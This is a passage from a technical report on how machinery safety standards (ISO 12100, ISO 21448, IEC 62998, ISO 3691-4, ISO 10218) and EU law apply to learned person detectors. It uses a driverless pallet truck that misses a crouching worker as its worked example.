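For the fleet, this is one collision every two and a half years. The second scanner and the retraining reduce the misses to one in 1,000 encounters, which lowers the rate to 2 × 10⁻⁷ collisions per hour, as in that analysis. The lower top speed gives people more time, so one miss in ten ends in a collision instead of one in five. This reduces the rate to 10⁻⁷ collisions per hour, or one every 50 years for the fleet.

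The speed limit appears first because ISO 12100 puts inherently safe design ahead of sensors. This order is useful for learned perception because retraining on crouching people helps people who crouch, while slowing the truck also gives more time to people nobody has considered, such as a technician leaning out of a rack. It can also make a collision less severe. Slower trucks move fewer pallets, but ISO 12100 ranks safety ahead of the machine's ability to do its job, and ranks operating costs last.

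The maker leaves the handbook warning out of the risk calculation. The warehouse might respond to the warning by moving all labelling to a separate bench, which would reduce exposure further. The maker cannot rely on that reduction, which counts only towards the risk left after the user's measures.

The usual assessment would probably have caught the low scanner plane, but it could still have missed the crouching worker. The draft requires a detection zone positioned and shaped so that nobody can be in the danger zone undetected, and an assessor who checked this would see the gap above the plane. The natural response would be that the camera covers the gap. The draft tells the designer to consider how a sensor's ability to detect varies, but its examples are reflecting surfaces, sunlight, artificial light and impurities in the air, and it does not mention a person's posture or clothing. An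 assessor could go through those examples, find the aisle well lit and clean, and record the camera as effective.

The performance level would not reveal the mistake either. With every part intact, the truck fails to stop for a crouching person 10⁻⁵ times per hour, 10 to 100 times the rate of dangerous failures in the PL d band.

### Does ISO 12100 already cover the problem?

Some in machinery safety hold that ISO 12100 already deals with every hazard, so SOTIF adds only new vocabulary. The clearest statement of the first claim is in ISO/TR 22100-5, *Safety of machinery* (2021), a technical report from ISO's machinery safety committee, TC 199. It concludes that the ISO 12100 method can "completely" address the risks AI introduces, as long as the manufacturer addresses them within a specified intended use and specified limits.

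The definitions support the committee. Unlike ISO 26262, ISO 12100 does not tie hazards to malfunctioning behaviour. It defines a hazard as any potential source of harm, so the moving truck is a hazard even if nothing is wrong with it. A malfunction is a failure to perform an intended function, even if no part is broken, so a truck meant to stop for people has malfunctioned if it drives into one. The designer also has to consider whether each protective measure is suitable and identify the circumstances that can result in harm. Read literally, this requires the designer to look for triggering conditions. The 2025 draft goes further and lists, among the causes of hazardous machine behaviour, a rate of false negatives (here, people the detector misses) above an acceptable limit.

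The technical report's examples show how the committee reached its conclusion. A weed sprayer uses learned image recognition to decide which plants to spray, and a cab protects the operator from the spray even when the recognition is wrong. A laser cutter learns better ways to push finished parts out of a metal sheet, while guards keep people away from the cutting table. In both cases, the learned component can make mistakes without creating a new hazard for people.

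The third example is a driverless vehicle in a plant where people walk. Here AI does affect safety, because it chooses the route and speed and may make the vehicle go faster, turn suddenly or enter places without enough clearance. The committee's remedy is to limit the vehicle's speed and add a sensor system that detects bystanders and slows or stops the vehicle. This is sound as long as the sensor system can be trusted. The report, however, excludes safety systems that themselves use AI, such as safety-related sensors that use AI. It also excludes AI designed to act beyond specified limits with unpredictable effects.

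The pallet truck has the opposite arrangement, since its learned component is supposed to protect people. The committee's "completely" therefore does not apply to the truck. ISO still lists the technical report as current, and the 2025 draft of ISO 12100 refers designers to it for more information on AI, but the report does not cover learned person detectors.

The opposing view is that a protective function assumed to detect people needs its own analysis of when it fails to detect them. Koopman and Widen make the general argument for road vehicles. For machinery, Pierrick Balaire of the testing company Intertek takes a similar position in an article published by Cristal Standards (2025). He argues that a trained model differs fundamentally from a conventionally programmed system, even after its developers have fixed its parameters, and that makers should prepare for more testing and validation.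 He discusses EU law rather than ISO 12100, and he does not propose a SOTIF analysis. Intertek sells assurance services for AI, so it has a commercial interest in the stricter reading.

ISO's committee is right about the concepts, but those concepts alone are not enough for a learned detector. A rule against too many false negatives is useful only if the maker knows what the limit is, which people and conditions to test, and how much testing is enough. ISO 12100 leaves all of this open, while ISO 21448 at least provides a procedure for working it out. The maker can follow that procedure without a second risk assessment for the pallet truck, by analysing the detector's limits at the safeguarding step and carrying the result into the estimate of remaining risk, as in the second version of the entry.

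How much risk may remain is also in dispute. IBF Solutions reports that the French labour ministry objected that a new flowchart in the draft lets a designer stop as soon as the risk counts as tolerable, without following the risk-reduction sequence that EU law prescribes. The pallet truck's designer could then accept a known rate of misses without first trying a lower speed. A third draft, published in the summer of 2026, keeps the flowchart.

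### What EU law requires

The EU's Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, sets the health and safety requirements that machines must meet before anyone can sell them in the EU. It replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027, which the EU corrected from 14 January, according to IBF Solutions. Its first annex includes safety components that use machine learning to perform safety functions and have fully or partially "self-evolving behaviour". An independent body has to assess these components, so the maker cannot just declare that they comply.

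The Regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour". In everyday language, the phrase suggests a system that keeps learning after sale, but the parameters of the pallet truck's detector stay fixed until the maker issues an update. Balaire reads the term more broadly, to cover any behaviour that came from learning, including that of a detector trained once and then frozen. His argument has some force for safety, since a frozen detector can miss a crouching worker just as a continuously learning one can. But this is one company's interpretation, and a court or regulator could decide otherwise. For many person detectors, the answer may determine whether an outside body ever examines them.

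The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, used to add a second set of requirements. It treats an AI system as high-risk if the system is a safety component of a product that needs third-party assessment, so a maker using a learned detector could have faced both laws. EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe, gives a vision system that detects humans as an example of this overlap in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026).

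On 27 July 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI (Regulation 2026/1744) moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's first annex. According to the law's recitals, published by EUR-Lex, AI systems in Section B products follow the rules for their own sector and are mostly not directly subject to the AI Act. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* requires the European Commission to add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's provisions on matters such as risk management, training data, accuracy, record-keeping, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

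For a learned person detector, several of these subjects are close to those in ISO 21448. Requirements on training data could address the shortage of crouching people in that data, and monitoring after sale would fill one of the gaps in ISO 12100. EUROGIP cautions that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes and how well it adapts the requirements to machines. The recitals also allow for member states to permit tests of such systems in real conditions, if they first adopt a framework for them. Such a framework could cover a trial of the pallet trucks in a working warehouse.

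The deadline for the new AI requirements will fall about 18 months after the Machinery Regulation starts to apply. The Regulation's general health and safety requirements apply throughout that period. Makers can normally show that they meet such requirements by following a harmonised standard, which the EU recognises for this purpose, but EUROGIP reports that no harmonised machinery standard yet addresses AI. Until one does, a maker may rely on harmonised standards written for the AI Act to show that its high-risk AI meets the corresponding machinery requirements.

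Even the general standard may not be ready. Voting on the third draft of ISO 12100 opened on 20 July 2026, according to Certifico's *ISO/DIS 12100.3* (2026), an entry on an Italian safety-information site, and Certifico later recorded that it had closed on 15 September. Certifico also noted that the 2010 edition is not harmonised under the new Regulation and does not cover all of its requirements, so the Regulation could take effect without a general standard to support it. IBF Solutions expects that the standards bodies will, at most, have time to readopt the 2010 edition. A maker selling pallet trucks in early 2027 would then be using a risk-assessment standard written before learned person detectors were a concern.

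## What do machinery standards demand of a sensor that protects people?

Machinery standards include a product standard for testing the pallet truck's laser scanner, which is a familiar type of device. The truck's camera has to tell people from pallets and shelving, which that standard's tests don't cover. For the camera, a maker can use IEC 62998, a newer series that covers several of the same issues as ISO 21448.

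### Tests for known types of sensor

IEC 61496, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), covers electro-sensitive protective equipment, meaning devices such as light grids and laser scanners that stop a machine when a person or limb comes too close. It sorts them by safety performance into types 2, 3 and 4. The tests use objects that represent parts of an adult's body and are described by their geometry and reflectivity. For the truck's scanner, the object might be a dark cylinder about as thick as a leg. This works well for a laser scanner because thin, dark objects are among the hardest for it to detect, so a scanner that detects the cylinder will very probably detect a leg in ordinary trousers too.

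IEC (2019) explains the limits of this approach in the introduction to IEC TS 62998-1, *Safety-related sensors used for the protection of persons*. IEC 61496 gives clear guidance, but only for certain technologies, typical indoor industrial conditions, and adults. Makers of newer sensors, such as radar or devices that classify objects, had therefore relied on general functional-safety standards like IEC 61508 and ISO 13849. These standards leave the design open, but IEC judged that they give too little guidance to prevent "insufficient capability to detect the specified object in certain environmental conditions". ISO 21448 would call this a performance insufficiency.

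IEC issued Part 1 as a technical specification, which it does when a subject is still developing or lacks the support for a full standard. Part 1 applies only where a product standard is missing or incomplete, so the truck's scanner can stay under IEC 61496 while the camera comes under Part 1. The series defines a *safety-related sensor* as a sensor that people's protection depends on, and two or more of them can form a safety-related sensor system.

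### From intended use to validation

Under Part 1, the work begins with the intended use. IEC (2020) gives worked examples in Part 2, *Examples of application*. One is a 30 kg mail robot that drives on the pavements of a university campus by day. Wheelchairs are allowed on these pavements, but bicycles are not. Children up to ten are with an adult or under control, and older children may walk alone. People approach the robot at no more than 0.8 m/s. IEC notes that this speed departs from ISO 13855, which machine designers use for approach speeds, and justifies it by the notices and warning signals that tell people not to run.

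ISO 12100 treats rules of this kind as relatively unreliable, and a student running late could break this one. The description of the robot's task matters even more, because the robot makes a protective stop when "a standing or walking person" enters its stop zone, which leaves out a student sitting on the kerb. IEC cautions that its examples do not rest on a comprehensive analysis, so the omission may be a slip, but the pallet truck's maker could easily make the same one. IEC also applies the same ten steps, from intended use to the information for the user, to a pavement-cleaning robot on the same campus.

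Once the risk assessment has set the sensor's required performance class, the maker lists the *object classes* and their *physical properties*. People are the most important class. In public places, this class can include wheelchairs, walking sticks and infusion stands. Other classes are hazardous objects, such as a bicycle on a footpath, and things in the surroundings that could interfere with detection. The properties are measurable, such as size, position, speed and material, and each has limits. For the truck's camera, posture would count as part of a person's geometry, but only if the maker listed it.

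The *sensing zone* is everything the sensor covers. The sensor has to detect people or hazards in the *safety-related zone*, and it detects objects needed for ordinary work, such as pallets, in the *automation-related zone*. The mail robot has two safety-related zones. It slows down when a person is in one and stops when a person is in the other.

The maker then specifies the *environmental influences*. *Ensuring the Safe Detection of Persons w/ 2D Lidar* (Nehrkorn and Glieden, 2019), a presentation by the sensor maker SICK, gives an example with temperatures from −40 to +40 °C and up to 6 mm of rain a minute. The example has no figures for snow, fog and icing, which need field tests. An outdoor laser scanner was certified in 2019, so the approach can work for a sensor with well-understood physics. That is weak evidence that it would work for a learned detector, because engineers can measure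 how rain and fog weaken a laser's signal, while a change in the scene can affect a trained model in ways that nobody predicted.

Bad conditions can make the truck stop needlessly. They can also stop a sensor from detecting while the truck drives on, which IEC calls *failure to danger*. The maker specifies the conditions in which the sensor operates normally and those in which it does not fail to danger. The camera is therefore allowed to fail when low sun shines through a dock door, as long as the system recognises the glare and stops the truck. According to Nehrkorn and Glieden, the maker can show either that failure to danger does not occur, or that losses of detection stay below a limit for a given rate of demands. Failure to detect a crouching worker in good light is harder to deal with, because the image is perfect and nothing triggers a stop.

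A sensor can also supply *confidence information* with its output. A scanner might report a distance and its uncertainty, and a detector might report a person together with the probability that this decision is right. The truck could slow down when confidence is low. These figures have to come from evidence, and *Sensor technologies and algorithms*, Part 3 of the series (IEC, 2023), suggests deriving them from verification test results. A score that a detector computes for itself is not necessarily the probability that its decision is right.

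*Fusion* combines the outputs of several sensors. The mail robot uses three, mainly to enlarge its zones. When two sensors cover the same space and their errors are independent, their miss rates multiply. For example, if a scanner missed one leg in 1,000 and a camera missed one person in 100, together they would miss one in 100,000. But the scanner always misses the crouching worker, so in that case the pair is no better than the camera alone. Part 1 also caps the performance class of a two-sensor combination.

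*Validation* checks the result against the intended use, by analysis, tests or both. Simulation can replace some physical tests. For radar, Part 3 also allows validation by field test, and the manufacturer chooses how long the test lasts, considering the performance class.

### Performance classes and missed people

The series has six performance classes, from A to F. Nehrkorn and Glieden match them to the performance levels of ISO 13849 and to the safety integrity levels (SIL) of IEC 61508, which run from 1 to 4. According to them, class B requires a coverage probability above 1 − 10⁻⁵ at one demand an hour. *Coverage probability* is the chance that the true value lies within the interval the sensor outputs, for example within 40 mm of the measured distance. The same figures apply to the *decision probability* of a yes-or-no output, such as "person" or "no person", which is the chance that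 the output is right.

SICK's slides describe Part 1 as an International Standard, which it was not, so they may follow an earlier draft. The class B figure nevertheless agrees with the standard's own table, which Morikawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, reprint along with the formula behind it:

P > 1 − L / D

Here *P* is the required probability, *L* is the highest tolerable frequency of dangerous failures per hour, and *D* is the number of demands per hour. PL b allows just under 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, so at one demand an hour the sensor must be wrong less than once in 100,000 demands. Solving the formula for *D* gives the demand rates that the other classes imply. The last column applies the limits to the fleet's 200,000 hours a year, with every wrong output counted as a missed person.

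| Class | PL | SIL | Wrong outputs per demand, below | Implied demands | Missed people per year in the fleet, below (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | a | – | 2.4 × 10⁻³ | 1 a day | 20 |
| B | b | – | 10⁻⁵ | 1 an hour | 2 |
| C | c | 1 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 an hour | 0.6 |
| D | d | 2 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 4 an hour | 0.2 |
| E | e | 3 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 4 an hour | 0.02 |
| F | – | 4 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 4 an hour | 0.002 |

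If one miss in five ends in a collision, a class B fleet at its limit would hit two people every five years. This is 2 × 10⁻⁶ collisions per hour, four times the trucks' acceptance criterion. Class D would lower the rate to 2 × 10⁻⁷, below the criterion. These misses are in addition to the hardware failures that the performance level allows.

The class figure is an average over all demands, so it can hide a high miss rate for one group of people. Suppose the truck misses one crouching person in 100 and nobody else, and one person crouches in its path every 1,000 hours. At four demands an hour, this is one miss in 400,000 demands, ten times the class D limit. In a busier aisle with 40 demands an hour, nearly all from people walking, the same truck misses as many people as before, but the rate falls to one miss in 4 million demands, which just reaches the class D figure. The formula prevents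 this if the maker enters the true demand rate, because the limit then becomes ten times stricter, but Part 3 also accepts the table.

These figures are much easier to demonstrate for a distance sensor than for a person detector. If a scanner's errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 9 mm, about one reading in 100,000 is off by more than 40 mm. The maker can estimate the standard deviation from a few thousand readings and use it to calculate the probability of large errors, although real errors may be more extreme than the normal curve predicts. Morikawa and Matsubara apply this method to a learned component that measures distance. They judge that it needs little development work and no extra hardware, but note a lack of experience with it.

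A detector that only reports whether a person is present gives the maker no such curve to extrapolate from. By the same 95% calculation as in the ISO 21448 annex, class B would require 300,000 encounters without a miss and class D 12 million. At four encounters an hour, the fleet would need 15 years to reach the class D figure. The encounters would also have to be separate, since a thousand images of one crouching worker are little evidence that the detector will detect the next one.

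### People outside the limits

The probabilities apply only to objects within limits the maker sets, so the choice of limits can matter more than the performance class. A note in Part 3 says that such limits are typically "not rated as known in functional safety". The wording is obscure, but IEC contrasts the limits with the evaluation of random failures in electronics and of reliable detection inside the limits. Its example is the maximum size of a person, which standards widely set at the 95th percentile, so 5% of people exceed it. People above this limit are usually easy to detect, but it would be more dangerous to leave small people, low postures or dark clothing outside the limits in the same way.

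The required probability covers only detection within the limits, so a missed person beyond them drops out of the calculation, although the note does not say outright that such a miss is no failure. If, for illustration, 5% of the people who step in front of the truck are outside the limits and the detector misses one in 100 of them, these misses alone amount to one in every 2,000 people who step in front of the truck. That is 2,000 times the figure for class D, and the truck could still be rated class D.

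IEC says that makers should base limits on sources such as standards, published research, field data and the risk assessment. It warns that inappropriate limits can increase the risk of unreliable detection. If a maker's risk analysis identifies people with other properties, such as unusually dark work clothes, the maker should use those properties instead or in addition. But IEC also warns that limits can make a sensor uneconomic or technically infeasible. For clothing, the reflectance range in Part 3 varies with the performance class, so a sensor for low-risk work need not detect the darkest garments. Cost and risk therefore help determine which people a sensor must be able to detect, before anyone measures its miss rate.

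### Algorithms built from training data

The first assessments under Part 1 showed IEC that sensor makers needed more guidance on algorithms, which Part 3 provides. It divides algorithms into those derived from written requirements and those built with a machine learning model and training data. A signal-strength threshold could belong to either group, depending on whether an engineer derived it from the requirements or a model learned it from examples.

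Part 3 also sorts algorithms into three kinds by purpose. The first kind detects objects, as the truck's person detector does. The second improves the dependability of detection, for example by filtering out loose plastic wrap that would otherwise stop the truck repeatedly. Such a filter could also remove a person under a plastic sheet, so Part 3 prohibits algorithms of this kind from causing a failure to danger. The third kind provides confidence information.

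The maker of a learned algorithm must apply a data-quality standard such as ISO/IEC 25012 to ensure that the training data are of "sufficient quality". The maker must also verify how the data affect detection and check that the tests represent the intended use. A general data-quality standard can help with wrong labels and missing records, but only an analysis of the truck's intended use in the warehouse can determine whether its images need to include crouching people.

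Part 3 requires algorithms that improve dependability to be tested both at the limits of people's physical properties and within those limits. For a laser scanner, tests at the limits provide most of the evidence, because lighter clothing only makes a person easier to detect. A learned detector has no such order of difficulty. It may detect the tallest and shortest people in a test but miss someone of average height who is carrying a box. Tests within the limits are therefore at least as important for a learned detector, but Part 3 explicitly requires both kinds only for algorithms that improve dependability. For algorithms that achieve detection, it requires tests based on the physical properties of all objects, which a manufacturer could interpret as a weaker requirement.

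After release, the maker must have measures to analyse changes in the objects, the surroundings or the intended use, and to check whether the training data already cover them. IEC notes that small changes can be hidden and still seriously affect detection. New winter jackets for warehouse staff would be such a change.

### The choice of development standard

Software written from requirements has to meet functional-safety standards such as IEC 61508. For learned algorithms, the maker may use either those standards or general systems and software engineering standards, such as ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026 or the ISO/IEC 25000 series. This looks like a weakness, because learned algorithms are harder to verify but have the more lenient option.

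Morikawa and Matsubara give the best argument for the choice. They point out that a learned component can produce wrong outputs even if its developers follow a reliable process perfectly. Engineers cannot trace its behaviour to individual requirements or review its parameters line by line, and they have to validate the whole system again after any retraining. They also read IEC 61508 as advising against artificial intelligence for fault correction. If IEC had insisted on functional-safety standards alone, makers would have had to give up learned detectors or claim compliance with steps they could not really carry out.

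The truck's weakness with crouching people came from the choice of images, so functional-safety standards would not have exposed it. The required detection probabilities and the tests against object properties apply whichever development standard the maker chooses.

The choice is more worrying for ordinary programming mistakes, such as a reversed comparison. A learned detector comes with a good deal of conventional software that resizes images, discards weak detections and passes the result to the brakes. Functional-safety standards have established methods against errors in such code, but a maker who counts all this software as part of the learned algorithm may not have to apply them. A sensible maker would apply IEC 61508 to the conventional code and use the alternative only for the trained model, but Part 3 does not clearly require this split. Part 3 also predates ISO/PAS 8800, a road-vehicle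 specification for AI, and lists no AI-safety standard among the options. Two makers could therefore present very different evidence for sensors of the same class.

A customer may not notice the difference. Nehrkorn and Glieden report that the label and instructions state the PL or SIL, but the label omits the performance class. If the label reads "PL d", the warehouse would have to check the information for use to find out which postures and clothes the maker tested.

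### Comparison with ISO 21448

| Subject | ISO 21448 | IEC 62998 series |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | A whole vehicle function | A sensor or a combination of sensors |
| Conditions of use | Operational design domain | Intended use, limits of use and environmental limits |
| Weakness | Functional insufficiency | Insufficient systematic capability, including the ability to detect |
| What exposes it | Triggering conditions within a scenario | Object properties, interfering objects and the environment |
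| Dangerous result | Hazardous behaviour of the vehicle | Failure to danger of the sensor |
| Tolerable level | Acceptance criterion that the developer sets | Performance class with fixed numerical limits |
| Evidence | Validation targets that the developer justifies | Required probabilities, with tests and analysis |
| Learned components | General treatment, mainly in an annex | Rules on training data, verification and maintenance |
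| Unknown hazardous scenarios | A separate area and a clause on exploring it | No separate category |
| Changes after release | Monitoring in the field restarts the process | Analysis of changes in objects, environment and use |

The main advantage of the IEC series is its numerical limits. An outsider can check a class D sensor against its limit, whereas ISO 21448 does not require a developer to quantify risk. The limits also correspond directly to the performance level that a robot maker's risk assessment has already set.

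ISO 21448 is stronger on scenarios than the IEC series, which describes a situation by separate properties such as size, speed, reflectivity and rainfall. That suits a sensor whose response depends on a few physical quantities. But the detector could miss the crouching worker even if his clothes, speed and lighting were all within their limits, because of how his posture and the pallet look together. Such combinations are easy to overlook in a list of separate properties, although Part 3 allows tests to combine properties.

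Because the IEC series has no category for unknown scenarios, a maker who follows it could test every listed object and condition, reach the required class and stop, which a developer working through Clause 11 of ISO 21448 could not do. The series comes closest to addressing this with *practical use*, meaning the real situations and events in which people use the sensor. Part 3 allows training data to come from practical use, which it notes can go beyond the intended use. Images from a working warehouse, for example, might well include somebody crouching on a pallet. But Part 3 also allows the maker to draw the data from the intended use alone.

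The definitions leave a similar gap. The 2026 draft of the next edition of Part 1 defines a loss of detection capability as an event in which detection fails within the limits of use that the manufacturer specifies. The missed crouching worker is therefore a loss of detection if those limits cover "people", but not if they cover only "standing and walking people". A manufacturer could close much of this gap by using the ISO 21448 search for triggering conditions to set the limits, and then the IEC classes to measure performance within them.

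### From technical specification to full standard

IEC is turning Part 1 into an International Standard. iTeh Standards' *prEN IEC 62998-1* (2026), a catalogue entry with an extract from the committee draft, records that IEC circulated the draft on 6 February 2026 and closed the vote on 1 May. CENELEC, the European electrical standards body, voted in parallel. By mid-May, the draft had reached the stage at which the results go to the committee, but the entry did not give the outcome. It listed 5 September 2027 as the publication date, more than seven months after the EU's Machinery Regulation starts to apply.

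The draft has a wider scope than the 2019 specification, which applied only where product standards fell short. It applies whenever sensors protect people, and an annex explains how it relates to IEC 61496 and the functional-safety standards. It adds requirements on hazardous radiation from the sensors and on security vulnerabilities, which ISO 21448 leaves to other standards. The rules on simulation, which previously covered design, now also cover models for installation, operation, maintenance and modification. A maker may also consider practical use when deciding which performance class a sensor needs.

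The draft makes ISO 26262 binding by reference, but not ISO 21448. It also makes Part 3 binding, so Part 3's rules for learned algorithms, including the choice between functional-safety and general software standards, would become part of a full standard's requirements.

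## How are a robot's permitted operating conditions defined?

A robot's maker defines the robot's permitted operating conditions in an operational design domain (ODD), which covers the whole machine, not just one sensor. Car makers share a vocabulary for writing ODDs. Makers of industrial robots have to combine that vocabulary with zone rules for vehicles and distance rules for robot arms.

### From roads to warehouses

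Under ISO 21448, a robot's operational design domain (ODD) can include conditions of place, time and environment, as well as conditions of the system itself, such as its speed, computing capability and sensing capability. A pallet truck could therefore leave its ODD if its computer overheats and processes fewer images per second, even if nothing in the aisle changes.

The definition does not list the attributes to specify. For roads, the usual lists are PAS 1883, from the British standards body BSI, and the later international standard ISO 34503. Both sort conditions into scenery (such as road type and surface), environmental conditions (weather, airborne particles, lighting and connectivity) and dynamic elements (other traffic and the vehicle itself). The main benefit of such a list is that it helps a maker notice conditions they have not yet specified, such as the lighting range.

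These groups also apply indoors, but most of their contents change. Under scenery, the floor replaces the road surface, and its slope, coating and dampness affect braking. Racking replaces kerbs and lanes, and staff can rearrange it over a weekend. Reflective surfaces, such as polished steel and stretch film, need a separate entry because they can disturb laser scanners.

Among the environmental conditions, rain and fog matter mainly near dock doors. Lighting depends on the lamps, their age and dimming schedule, and any sunlight coming through the doors. Connectivity depends on the site's wireless network. Koopman and Widen describe mass strandings of robotaxis. People attributed one of these to a concert that overloaded the mobile network, although the concert was not on the street where the cars stopped. Forty pallet trucks on one network could stop together in the same way.

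The dynamic elements change most. Traffic now consists of forklifts, hand trucks and people on foot. Clothing and posture need their own entry because the road-user class "pedestrians" does not cover them. The load also matters because a tall one can block the camera and a heavy one can lengthen the stopping distance.

A maker can define a robot's operating domain by listing either the permitted conditions or the forbidden ones. Listing the permitted conditions is safer for a learned detector, because any condition nobody thought of falls outside the domain. If the maker lists forbidden conditions instead and nobody thinks of crouching workers, the domain includes them by default.

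### Zones for mobile robots

ISO 3691-4 (ISO, 2023) covers driverless pallet trucks and other autonomous mobile robots, and classifies the zones where they work. This report describes what a truck may do in some of these zones using two secondary sources. One is TÜV Rheinland's *ISO 3691-4:2020 A Standard for Automated Guided Vehicles* (2021), a testing company's guide to the previous edition. The other, a blog article by the vendor Fabrico, is weaker evidence.

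| Zone | Definition in ISO 3691-4 | What the truck may do |
|---|---|---|
| Operating zone | Defined area in which a truck operates | Travel at its rated speed if person detection is active and there is enough clearance |
| Operating hazard zone | Part of the operating zone where a person can be exposed to a hazard, such as a load transfer area | Travel at 0.3 m/s with detection muted, given floor markings or extra warnings |
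| Restricted zone | Enclosed space intended to keep out unauthorised people | Work near trained staff, under conditions from the risk assessment |
| Confined zone | Enclosed space intended to keep everybody out | Run with reduced protective measures |
| Public zone | Space open to people without training or awareness | Nothing under this standard, which does not cover the additional hazards there |

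The two speeds come from a table that TÜV Rheinland reproduces in part. They apply where the truck has more than 500 mm of clearance on both sides and ahead. Detection must reach PL d, and the truck must stop before its rigid parts or its load touch a stationary person.

The pallet truck that hit the crouching worker had active detection, so in a wide enough aisle it would have met the conditions for its rated speed. The zone rules depend on whether detection is switched on, so they cannot replace evidence about whom it detects. According to TÜV Rheinland, the 2020 edition also excludes people who step sideways into the truck's path from its scope. The scope of the 2023 edition has no such exclusion, which matters for a worker who leans out from a pallet.

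Climate is the only part of the surroundings with clear figures. The 2020 edition's normal conditions include a minimum of 5 °C indoors and a maximum of 40 °C for up to an hour. ISO excludes the additional hazards of freezer applications, so an integrator who moves the trucks into a cold store has to assess those hazards separately. The zone definitions do not cover lamps or clothing.

### Distance for robot arms

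People come within reach of a fixed arm while it works in place. ISO 10218-2 (ISO, 2025) covers this situation in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. It doesn't cover how an arm mounted on a driverless truck travels, so a maker who put an arm on the pallet truck would need ISO 3691-4 for the driving.

Speed and separation monitoring, one way to protect people near a robot arm, slows or stops the robot as somebody approaches. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2011 edition of ISO 10218 did not address collaborative robots and that the specification ISO/TS 15066 covered them in 2016. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 incorporates most of that specification and puts the separation distance in a binding annex.

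The protective separation distance *S*ₚ is the smallest gap at which the robot can still stop before it reaches the person:

*S*ₚ = *S*ₕ + *S*ᵣ + *S*ₛ + *C* + *Z*d + *Z*ᵣ

*Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) gives values for a small arm that moves at 0.3 m/s, reacts in 0.08 seconds and stops in another 0.15 seconds. The braking distance below assumes uniform braking after the reaction time, as in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026).

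| Term | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *S*ₕ | Distance the person covers while the robot reacts and brakes, at 0.8 m/s | 0.184 m |
| *S*ᵣ | Distance the robot covers while it reacts | 0.024 m |
| *S*ₛ | Distance the robot covers while it brakes | 0.023 m |
| *C* | Intrusion distance, how far a hand can reach in before the sensor registers it | 0.080 m |
| *Z*d | Uncertainty about the person's position | 0.020 m |
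| *Z*ᵣ | Uncertainty about the robot's position | 0.020 m |
| *S*ₚ | Total | 0.35 m |

More than half of the total distance comes from the person's speed. The study used 0.8 m/s because the workspace was small. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) cites the ISO 13855 constants of 1.6 m/s for a walking body and 2 m/s for a reaching hand or arm, which would raise the distance to 0.53 m and 0.63 m respectively.

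A designer can also turn the rule round. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) uses the measured distance *S* to cap the robot's speed towards the person. If the person approaches at *v*ₕ, the robot reacts in time *T* and brakes uniformly at rate *a*, and *U* stands for *C* + *Z*d + *Z*ᵣ, the limit is

*v*max = √(*v*ₕ² + (*aT*)² + 2*a*(*S* − *U*)) − *aT* − *v*ₕ

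The small arm brakes at 2 m/s². It may move at up to 0.71 m/s when somebody is walking towards it from 1 m away. If the uncertainty about the person's position rises from 2 cm to 20 cm, the limit falls to 0.56 m/s. A less accurate sensor therefore reduces productivity, but the arm can still stop in time.

Real installations are often simpler. The cells in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) use a horizontal laser scanner with two fields. The robot runs at its nominal speed when the outer field is clear, stops when somebody enters the inner one, and changes speed linearly in between. Like the pallet truck's scanner, a horizontal scanner cannot detect anything above its plane.

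The formula accounts for small errors in a person's measured position, but it has no term for a person the sensor misses. If a learned detector misses the nearest worker, *S* becomes the distance to the next person it detects, and the arm may speed up. A maker who uses a learned detector for separation monitoring therefore needs a limit on the detector's miss rate as well as a value for *Z*d.

### A domain for the pallet truck

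The table is a short version of what the pallet truck's maker might write. All its figures are illustrative, but the temperature range, clearance and slow speed follow the ISO 3691-4 values above.

| Attribute | Permitted range | How the truck checks it | What it does outside the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Mapped aisles of one hall, no yard | Position on the map | Stops at the boundary |
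| Floor | Dry concrete, slope up to 2% | Tilt sensor, wheel slip | Slows to 0.3 m/s, stops if slip continues |
| Temperature | 5 to 40 °C | Thermometer | Parks |
| Lighting | 150 to 1,000 lux, no direct sun on the camera | Separate light meter, overexposed areas in the image | Slows to 0.3 m/s |
| Racking | As mapped, more than 500 mm clear on both sides | Scan compared with the map | Slows to 0.3 m/s and reports the place |
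| Reflective surfaces | No mirrors or bare polished steel at scanner height | Indirectly, when scan and map disagree | Slows to 0.3 m/s |
| Clothing and posture | People standing, walking or crouching, in types of clothing the maker tested | No check | No response |
| Traffic | Trained staff, forklifts up to 2.5 m/s | Badge readers at the doors | Fleet control stops the trucks in that hall |
| Load | Up to 1,000 kg and 1.6 m high | Load cell, light barrier | Refuses the load |
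| Network | A message at least every 0.5 seconds | Timer | Stops, away from fire exits if it can |
| Speed and computing | Up to 1.5 m/s, at least 10 images a second | Wheel sensors, image counter | Stops |

The maker would still have to show that 0.3 m/s is safe for each condition. The more serious gap is in the row for clothing and posture, because the truck cannot check these conditions and they caused the accident with the crouching worker.

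### Leaving the domain unnoticed

ISO 21448 describes a fallback that follows a failure or the detection of a problem, such as a sensor blocked by ice. A completely blocked camera is easy to recognise because the image goes dark or stops changing. Dim light is harder to recognise because it affects the same device that should detect it. The software still processes the image as normal, and the detector returns an empty list of people, exactly as it would in an empty aisle.

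A separate instrument can check simple physical conditions without depending on the camera. A light meter, for example, measures the light at the truck, but not in the shadow of a rack ten metres ahead. The maker could also mount markers at known places in the aisles and have the truck slow down when the camera fails to find one. This tests the lens and the lighting, but not whether the detector can recognise a person in a new kind of coat.

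Comparing sensors can also help. If the scanner detects something the size of a pair of legs where the camera detects nobody, the truck can slow down without determining which sensor is wrong. The comparison only works where both sensors cover the same space, so it would have failed for the crouching worker until the maker added the scanner at chest height.

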